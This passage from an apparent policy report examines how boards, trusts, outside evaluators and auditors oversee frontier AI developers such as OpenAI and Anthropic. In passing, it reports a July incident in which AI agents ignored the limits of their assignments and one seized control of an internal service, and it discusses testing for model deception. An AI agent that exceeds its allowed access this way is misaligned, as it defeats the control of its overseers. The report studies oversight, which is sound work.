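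Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, one of the critics who signed, has his own history with OpenAI, which subpoenaed him at home while defending itself against Musk. Yet Calvin told O'Brien in 2025 that Kolter seemed a good choice, and that he was "cautiously optimistic" if the committee could hire staff. His 2026 criticism rests on that condition, which he set before the incident. The coalition also rated OpenAI's commitment to let the committee halt releases as met.

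The committee can borrow OpenAI's employees, who know the systems far better than new analysts would, but these employees' jobs depend on the company they would be reporting on. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the July incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the committee that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking information about a new model design and said they had followed the company's norms for working with outsiders.

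The letter gives only their side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to dismiss them. Either way, the remaining staff could become more cautious, because they can't be sure what their colleagues did wrong. That would hurt the committee, since even an expert chair learns about most problems from employees who choose to raise them. Even two or three analysts whom the committee hired, paid and could protect would make it less dependent on employees coming forward. They could also read incident reports every day, which the directors can't.

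### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, did foundational work on training models from human feedback, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He has also worked in government on evaluating frontier models. His experience bears directly on the July incident, because alignment researchers study failures like that one, in which the agents ignored the limits of their assignments.

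The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that his appointment also met the requirement for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, about six weeks before the deadline.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee itself has so far given outsiders little evidence of this kind.

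Until September, the committee's three generalists had only one independent specialist whose views they could compare with management's. Now they have two, and if Kolter and Christiano disagree about a release, the generalists can hear the kind of debate that Goldman thought novices could learn from. Agreement between the two specialists is less informative, because they belong to the same research field and may share its blind spots.

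Christiano's appointment does much less to ease the shortage of time, because he is another part-time director and has kept his government post. In that post, he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Not For Private Gain predates his appointment, but its complaint about staff still applies.

### What an expert chair can and cannot supply

Kolter's testimony suggests that an expert chair is most valuable before a release, when the chair has a document to question and the launch can still be delayed. He can tell which data are missing and whether the answer he gets is good enough. Managers may also find it harder to ignore a machine-learning professor than a former general counsel, which might be part of the reason he met no pushback.

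A chair like this can also be a weakness if the other members always defer to him on technical questions, because nobody on the committee will catch his mistakes. Even if they know less than he does, Seligman and D'Angelo can prevent this by asking him to explain in writing why the evidence is good enough, and by privately asking the company's safety team the same question.

Experts can't act on incidents they don't hear about. Any duty to report incidents should therefore cover models in training and testing, including those that OpenAI doesn't plan to release, and the chair should be told within a day. Reports from people outside the chain of command would also help, and some might come from the four organisations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November. After a serious incident, the committee could also require OpenAI to get its consent before resuming tests.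 If that rule had been in place on 5 July, OpenAI would have had to explain to Kolter and Nakasone how an AI agent had taken control of an internal service, and why it was safe to resume two days later.

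## Choosing directors and trustees

OpenAI's safety committee now has two machine-learning researchers, Kolter and Christiano. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, but neither of its two members was an AI researcher in late October 2026. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, they were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The two companies face similar risks, so the difference raises the question of how many experts such a board needs and what it gives up to get them.

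### The case against a designated expert

*Board Oversight of AI* (April 2026), by Gesser, Juergens and Regner, sets out the drawbacks of appointing a director as the board's "AI expert". The three are partners at Debevoise & Plimpton, a law firm that advises companies and their boards. They argue that few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the other qualities a public company needs in a director. Other directors may defer to the expert, challenge management less and lose their incentive to learn about AI. People with deep expertise have also often worked in the technology industry, so they may own shares in AI companies or have ties to suppliers.

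Gesser and colleagues still think a company should appoint a good AI expert as a director if it finds one, and that every director needs basic AI literacy. They say AI is fundamental enough to require an expert on the board at only a very small percentage of companies. Frontier developers plainly belong to that group, but the three drawbacks don't all apply to them equally.

The shortage of candidates matters least. In March 2024, MSCI, which sells research to investors, used GPT-4 to read the biographies of 24,035 directors of listed companies. The model classified 2.4%, or about 580 people, as having direct expertise in AI. That category covered anyone with professional experience in machine learning, and far fewer people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. But a frontier developer needs only two or three such people, and it should be able to recruit them more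 easily than a bank or a retailer could.

Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem for frontier developers than for other companies. Most people who have built or tested frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. Less specialised technologists can have conflicts too. Jay Kreps, the head of the data software company Confluent, resigned from Anthropic's board in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) presumes that he had a conflict of interest. Academics and former government testers have fewer ties to developers, and a company can ask a new director to sell shares in competitors.

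Deference is harder to prevent, because at a frontier developer almost every important decision has a technical side. A simple calculation shows what it could cost. Suppose a safety report contains a serious flaw. An expert director has a 60% chance of noticing it, and a generalist who reads the report and asks questions has a 10% chance. If the directors succeed or fail independently, a board of seven has these chances of finding the flaw:

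| Experts among the seven directors | Generalists keep asking questions | Generalists leave it to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | Not applicable |
| One | 79% | 60% |
| Two | 91% | 84% |
| Three | 96% | 94% |

One expert whose colleagues stop asking questions is only slightly better than none. A second expert adds 12 percentage points if the generalists stay involved and 24 if they don't, while a third adds 5 and 10 respectively. These numbers are invented, and a second expert would probably add less in practice because experts from the same field will miss some of the same things. Still, two seems a sensible target for a board of this size. The third seat might be better filled by someone who knows security or has handled a dispute with a chief executive. Nobody on OpenAI's board in 2023 seems to have handled such a dispute before.

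### What Delaware law expects

Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and many other large US companies, does not require directors to be experts. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and outside experts. The directors must reasonably believe the subject is within the adviser's competence, and the company must have chosen outside experts with reasonable care. Gesser and colleagues explain that this gives directors a defence against accusations of carelessness.

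That defence doesn't help directors who never arranged to receive reports. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, about illegal payments by a health-care company, a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. They can be liable if they set up no such system or consciously ignore the one they have. Plaintiffs rarely win these cases, because they have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement.

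The Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to product safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board had no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that its managers handled safety. The court let the case proceed because the board had to make some effort to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

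Two years later a Delaware judge reached a similar decision about Boeing, after the two 737 MAX crashes. Boeing's shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board didn't discuss it regularly, and that managers had no duty to pass safety complaints to directors. They also alleged that the board treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and the parties settled for $237.5 million before a trial could test them. Boeing also agreed in the settlement to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

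Directors at Blue Bell and Boeing, like those at OpenAI before November 2023, allegedly had no reliable way to hear about safety problems. Boeing's directors could have asked for a monthly list of safety complaints without understanding flight software. A court would very likely treat dangerous model behaviour as mission critical for a frontier developer, so the developer's board should have a committee for it, a schedule of meetings and a rule about what managers must report.

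But a board can do all this and still approve a dangerous model. The law requires an honest effort to stay informed, and directors who read a misleading safety report and believe it have usually made that effort. The duty also protects outsiders only indirectly. As Anthropic points out in its explanation of its governance, only stockholders can sue directors. They sue on the company's behalf, over harm to the company. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for harm to outsiders, where directors' competence matters most.

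### Expert directors at banks

Nobody has enough data to measure whether expert directors make frontier AI developers safer. Researchers have studied boards in finance and accounting, where there are many companies and losses are easy to count.

In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (2009), the economists Hau and Thum used biographies to score 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks on 14 indicators of education, financial experience and management experience. Members at state-owned banks, where politicians often held seats, had much less financial and management experience than members at private banks. Banks whose boards scored lower on financial competence tended to lose more in the crisis.

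The sample has only 29 banks, so a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. State ownership also makes the result hard to interpret. Many of the regional state banks had borrowed heavily before they lost their government guarantees in 2005 and then needed somewhere to invest the money. They might have lost a great deal even with better boards.

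In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Minton, Taillard and Williamson found a quite different pattern among bank holding companies in the United States. Before the crisis of 2007–2008, banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk, as measured by both their balance sheets and their share prices. They performed slightly better than other banks before the crisis and much worse during it. The researchers tested whether this was because powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever they wanted, and found that this didn't account for the results.

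The two studies are easier to reconcile after considering what the directors were trying to achieve. Many German state banks bought complicated American mortgage securities that their boards probably didn't understand, and a board with more financial experience was better placed to recognise a bad investment. The American experts may have understood the risks and accepted them, because shareholders would receive the profits in good years while creditors and taxpayers would bear part of the losses in a disaster. Minton and colleagues think the risk-taking was consistent with serving shareholders, given what the directors knew at the time.

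This reading is plausible but unproven, since neither study could assign directors to banks at random. If it is right, expertise makes a board better at pursuing its goals, whether or not those goals are good for the public. A frontier developer that fills its board with brilliant researchers who own shares and want to beat its rivals might get faster releases as well as better questions about safety.

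A study of audit committees, which oversee companies' accounts, suggests that the kind of expertise matters too. In *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (2005), DeFond, Hann and Hu examined share prices over the three days around 702 appointments of outside directors to these committees. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert, but did not react when the member had broader financial experience, such as running a company. The rise was concentrated in companies that already had relatively strong governance.

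Share prices reflect what investors expected, and DeFond and colleagues didn't test whether the accounts improved. But their result fits the idea that a committee benefits most from people who know how to do its particular job. For a safety committee, that means someone who knows how tests for dangerous capabilities go wrong, which a successful software executive may not know. The result also suggests that an expert is of little use on a board that can't or won't act on the advice.

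### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has tried to change its directors' incentives. When it introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that AI can do enormous harm to people who have no dealings with the company, while corporate law ordinarily pushes directors towards stockholders' interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests against profit, but that status doesn't make them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore gave the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, the right to choose most of its directors.

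Anthropic completed its stock-market listing on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The trust now shares power with several other groups. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Shares | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | The trust | Elects and removes most of the directors, four out of seven |
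| Class F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors |
| Class A | The public, and also the founders | The remaining 49.9% on general matters |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |

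The trust could lose its majority on the board. One of its four directors is a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes the holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. If the employees backed the committee, the trust would control only three of the seven seats. A designated director who had come to side with the founders could also keep the seat against the trust's wishes.

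Employees probably know more about Anthropic's models than anyone else who votes on its directors. They can also have a lot of money at stake in the company's success. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly the whole staff threatened to leave unless the chief executive returned.

### The trustees

Anthropic told investors that it intends the trust to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust has lost most of its expertise in AI safety since 2023.

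| Trustee | Main background | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Global health; runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation | First group; has left |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | First group; has left |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | First group; left in 2024 for a US government post |
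| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | First group; has left |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Current |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | Left in August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist; former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist | Since October 2026 |

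Christiano is the only person on this list who had made a career of AI safety research, and he now helps to oversee OpenAI. Among the current trustees, Stubbs probably comes closest to evaluative competence. He helped show that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a surprising result that needed careful checking, and he advises the US government on defence technology as a member of JASON, a group of scientists. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he uses AI tools in his research every day and has written about how hard it is to reproduce AI-assisted results. He was senior adviser on generative AI for Harvard's main faculty until a few weeks before he joined the trust. *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that he helped faculty members get access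 to models including Anthropic's. This experience doesn't mean he knows how to test a model for deception, but he should be good at asking what would prove a claim wrong.

Bernanke knows a great deal about financial crises and institutions under pressure. When Anthropic announced his appointment, Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies. Anticipating those effects is part of Anthropic's mission, but his expertise won't help the trustees judge whether a director is asking the right questions about biological weapons.

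The trustees hold no shares, but they aren't completely free of financial interests. Kahn reports that Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But trustees who know that the company may hire them have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Barring them from jobs there for two or three years after they leave the trust would remove most of that reason. The current trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when Cuéllar joined, which gives the company some influence over who oversees it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

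It would matter less that the trustees are generalists if they had put AI experts on the board. In late October their three appointees were Narasimhan; Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela; and Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist. Dario Amodei is a leading AI researcher, but the other directors supervise him. OpenAI's board had the same problem in 2023.

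Narasimhan brings unusual experience with safety evidence. Drug companies have to prove to regulators that a product is safe before they sell it, so he has spent years working with evidence from trials, including trials that failed. Many of the questions about drug trials, such as whether the people tested resemble the people who will take the drug, have counterparts in AI testing. But he runs a large company full time, and he and Liddell are the only members of the safety and risk committee. They will need independent technical help to check a report hundreds of pages long.

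### What the trust hears before a release

The trust gets regular briefings and reviews Anthropic's risk reports, but a briefing won't necessarily come before a particular launch. The trust's shares also entitle it to notice of certain major actions, and loops gives two examples from the company's charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. An ordinary product launch is neither, since customers get access to the model but not a copy of it.

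It isn't clear whether the trust can block anything directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. In 2023 Anthropic mentioned only a right to be notified, and said it expected the board to make the important decisions. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring managers to let the board decide on a dangerous release.

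If the trust has no direct veto, trustees worried about a model can only try to persuade the directors they chose, or replace them if that fails. This is a slow way to stop a launch a few days off. It is better suited to a lasting problem, such as a board that keeps approving releases on weak evidence. To use this power well, trustees need a way to find out how good the board's safety decisions have been. An independent review of three or four past releases each year would give them one without requiring any trustee to run a test.

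### Whether the trust is powerless

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, raises the worry that the agreement governing the trust, which was not public, might have left the trustees with no real power. The essay notes that this could happen without bad intent, because it is hard to design a body that can act against people with huge sums at stake.

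In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's designers explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. They defended this as a failsafe because the trustees might misuse their position and the arrangement was an experiment. They also made the required majority grow over time. This approach is reasonable, but how well it protects the trust depends on the exact percentages.

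If the failsafe still applies, and the 50.1% of votes from the founders' new share counts towards it, no group of outside investors can dissolve the trust without the founders. To dissolve it themselves, the founders would need about half of the public's votes at a threshold of 75%, or about 70% of them at a threshold of 85%. So the trust now looks fairly safe from impatient investors, but rather less safe from founders who have persuaded others to join them. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they hold the share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Lichtenberg reports that the founders lose the share once the company that holds it has gone 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in it.

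The trust has the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, which is much more than most companies give anyone other than investors, but it wasn't making full use of that right. Kreps's seat, which belongs to the trust, was empty from May until at least late October. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, so the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to. Under the company's charter before the listing, loops found, the chief executive could usually break a tie. There is also no public sign that the trust has ever removed a director or changed a decision about a release.

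Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have no comparable independent body. Google's founders hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceXAI. Their directors can advise and object, but no independent body could keep a director on the board who pressed too hard over safety. Directors can have technical expertise without this protection. John Hennessy, who became Alphabet's chair in 2018, is a distinguished computer scientist and probably understands the technology better than any of Anthropic's trustees.

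### Filling an empty seat

The empty board seat was the trust's best opportunity to add technical knowledge, because the trustees could choose someone who had run dangerous-capability evaluations and was independent of management. The trust also had a vacancy, and an AI safety researcher in that seat could help the other trustees judge board candidates.

Generalists who choose an expert must judge knowledge they lack, which is Goldman's problem of the novice. But they have more time than a board does before a launch, and they can set a test. They could give each candidate an old safety report with a known gap, such as a report on the evaluations in which Anthropic's testers left out basic techniques, and ask the candidate to find the gap and explain it in plain language. An expert who finds the gap but can't explain it to the generalists would be a poor choice, because the other directors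 would have to take that person's word on technical questions.

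## Using outside evaluators, auditors and advisory committees

Finding an expert director can take months, and an oversight body can often get help faster from outsiders who test models, audit the company or advise on a decision. How useful they are depends on who selects and pays them, what they may see, who receives their findings and who may edit their report. If management controls all of this, the board may learn little from even an excellent evaluator that management would not have told it anyway.

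Outside evaluators used to work mainly on models that were nearly ready for release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these teams tested hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for starting sooner. Apollo, which tests whether models work against their developers, says that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo would gain work from this change, but it is right about the incident, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model involved.

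### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic then brought six METR staff into its offices. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The terms of these arrangements, described below, come mainly from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

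| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the four organisations and must approve each Transluce employee |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment, but Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| What they may see | Employee-like access to internal tools; for its first assessment, METR also read a private version of the risk report | An agreed scope for each assessor; Transluce gets a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
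| Who receives the findings | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions; OpenAI's safety committee also gets Transluce's full findings |
| Who may edit the report | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication; METR can disclose that redactions affected its findings | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
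| Size of the work | About two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks on the first assessment | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks from early December |

OpenAI's assessors get noticeably less access than Altman promised, and Transluce, one of the assessors, writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but said OpenAI seemed to be retreating from the pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

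The rules on talking to staff may matter more than the missing messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused. These rules keep Apollo from repeating gossip and protect OpenAI's secrets. But an engineer who has just watched the company dismiss three safety researchers is unlikely to approach an assessor who must tell the company about the contact. Apollo will therefore probably learn more from records than from worried staff.

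Transluce gives its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and can take a dispute over access directly to the committee's members. Kolter and Christiano will therefore have evidence that management has not summarised. Every board should copy this arrangement. Anthropic's trust and its board's safety committee need METR's unredacted findings at least as much as OpenAI's committee needs Transluce's.

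### What redaction does to a finding

In its first assessment inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making progress about 1.9 times as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

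That reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. But the redactions leave outside readers with a conclusion they can't check, so they have to decide how far to trust METR. Anthropic has no competitive reason to hide its research from its own board, so directors should read the full version and ask METR which redacted facts would most change a reader's mind.

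Public and private versions of a text can differ greatly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the speed-up of research as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator.

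In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A director who had read only the public sentence could have believed that the models were comfortably below that threshold. METR did not catch Anthropic in a false statement, but it restored the doubt that the public version had left out.

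### Experts whose clients are the companies they judge

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors relied on credit-rating agencies to judge whether mortgage securities were safe. The banks that assembled the securities chose and paid the agency, and they could switch to another if they expected a low rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission counted nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities that Moody's rated triple-A, its top rating, between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006.

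Another cause was that the agencies underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. An agency that charged investors might have made the same mistake. An earlier change gives clearer evidence about the effect of payment. Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. The finance researchers Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while it alone charged issuers, and the gap closed when Standard & Poor's began charging them too.

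Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. In some ways the incentives in AI are worse. Thousands of companies issue bonds, but only a few develop frontier models, so an evaluator that loses one client may lose a large part of its market.

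An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to make outside auditors more reliable. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of 473 plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had auditors randomly assigned, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and subjected to rechecks of some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. Because the changes were made together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the payment method alone. AI evaluators' work would also be harder to recheck, because whether a model would deceive its users is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney.

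METR has dealt with the payment problem by refusing money from AI companies and donations from people who work at frontier developers. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's fees. But it still needs access, which Anthropic controls. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to avoid a quarrel if the developer can decide not to invite it back.

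*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR understaffed, and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers.

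The social ties are a weakness, but METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which is some evidence that its staff can still reach unwelcome conclusions.

Other evaluators have commercial ties to the developers. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consulting firm and business partner. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. Work like this may well make models safer, but a board shouldn't count it as an independent check.

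A board committee or trust could reduce these conflicts by choosing the evaluator itself, for a term of two or three years that management can't cut short. The company would pay into a fund that the committee controls. Anthropic's trust already has part of this power over outside reviews of risk reports.

### Audits and levels of assurance

Embedded evaluators work under terms that each company negotiates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard system in which outside auditors use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Many of the people who worked on the proposal belong to organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have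 a stake in the idea as well as experience of the work.

For a non-specialist, the most useful contribution from Brundage and colleagues is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At the second level, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

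A director with AI literacy can use this scale without understanding the tests. If management reports that the company "passed an independent audit", the director can ask which level the audit reached and what the auditors had to take on trust. The scale also shows the limits of current audits, none of which could rule out serious deception by the company.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for audits. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. An AI auditor would often have to rely on personal judgement that outsiders can't inspect, whereas financial auditors can apply accounting rules that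 took decades to develop.

This objection is strong for questions such as whether a model is secretly misaligned, but much weaker for whether a monitor was running during a test, whether a safety panel approved a release, or whether staff reported an alert on time. Auditors could have checked all three at OpenAI in 2026 with existing methods. Boards could start with audits of facts like these and ask evaluators to publish their reasoning on the harder questions.

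Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law of this kind. The legal duty prevents a developer from cancelling the audit if it falls out with the auditor, which answers part of Gyges's complaint, but it doesn't guarantee that the auditor is competent. To check auditors' competence, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects and can discipline the firms that audit US public companies.

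Outside evaluation would require relatively few people. METR's first assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and covered one question. Spending that much effort every year on each of four areas of risk at the twelve companies with safety frameworks would take roughly 25 to 30 full-time staff. Full audits would need several times as many. Recruiting them would be difficult because few people can do the work well, and the developers employ many of those who can.

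### Advisory committees for drugs and reactors

Governments have used standing committees of outside experts for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, asks panels of doctors, statisticians and others whether it should approve certain drugs, though it doesn't have to follow their votes. The panels usually meet in public and hear from both the manufacturer and the FDA's own reviewers. This means they hear from people who know enough to challenge the manufacturer's case, which an AI developer's board usually doesn't.

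Researchers disagree about whether the agency is usually stricter or more lenient than its advisory committees when it departs from their votes. In 2019 Zhang, Schwartz and Ross reported on 376 voting meetings held between 2008 and 2015. The agency disagreed with 22% of the recommendations, and in three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee. Daval, Teng and colleagues studied drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's actions matched 88% of votes. On first approvals, it approved 142 of the 147 drugs that committees supported and 20 of the 60 they opposed, so most of those departures were more lenient than the committee's vote.

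The two studies covered different periods and different sets of decisions. Timing may also matter, because the agency can turn down a drug after a favourable vote, ask for more data and approve it later. Such a case counts as a disagreement only if the researcher uses the first decision rather than the last.

On either count, the agency usually follows its advisers, but it can overrule them because its own scientists have already studied the data. An AI company's board with no technical staff would find it much harder to explain why it rejected an evaluator's advice, so in practice it may have handed the decision to the evaluator. A board that has never disagreed with its adviser in twenty releases should check whether it is able to.

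The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has a firmer position in law than the FDA's panels. It has up to 15 members, whom the Commission appoints for four-year terms. By statute it reviews licence applications for power reactors and advises on hazards and safety standards, and it can take up safety questions on its own initiative. The FDA largely decides when to consult its panels, and Daval and colleagues found that the number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

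Congress gave the reactor committee this status because officials had ignored it. In 1956 the committee doubted there was enough information to be sure a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, issued the construction permit anyway and withheld the committee's report. The following year Congress wrote the committee into law and required it to publish its reports on licence applications.

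The committee had a clear effect ten years later, in 1966, when it reviewed two much larger reactors, Dresden 3 in Illinois and Indian Point 2 in New York. Its members worried that a melting core could break through the containment building. The companies strengthened their designs for emergency cooling, and at the committee's urging, the Atomic Energy Commission set up a task force on core melting. Emergency cooling then became a central part of reactor licensing. The committee could not veto a licence, but the regulator had to hear from it before issuing one, and its members could pursue a danger that the applicants had not emphasised.

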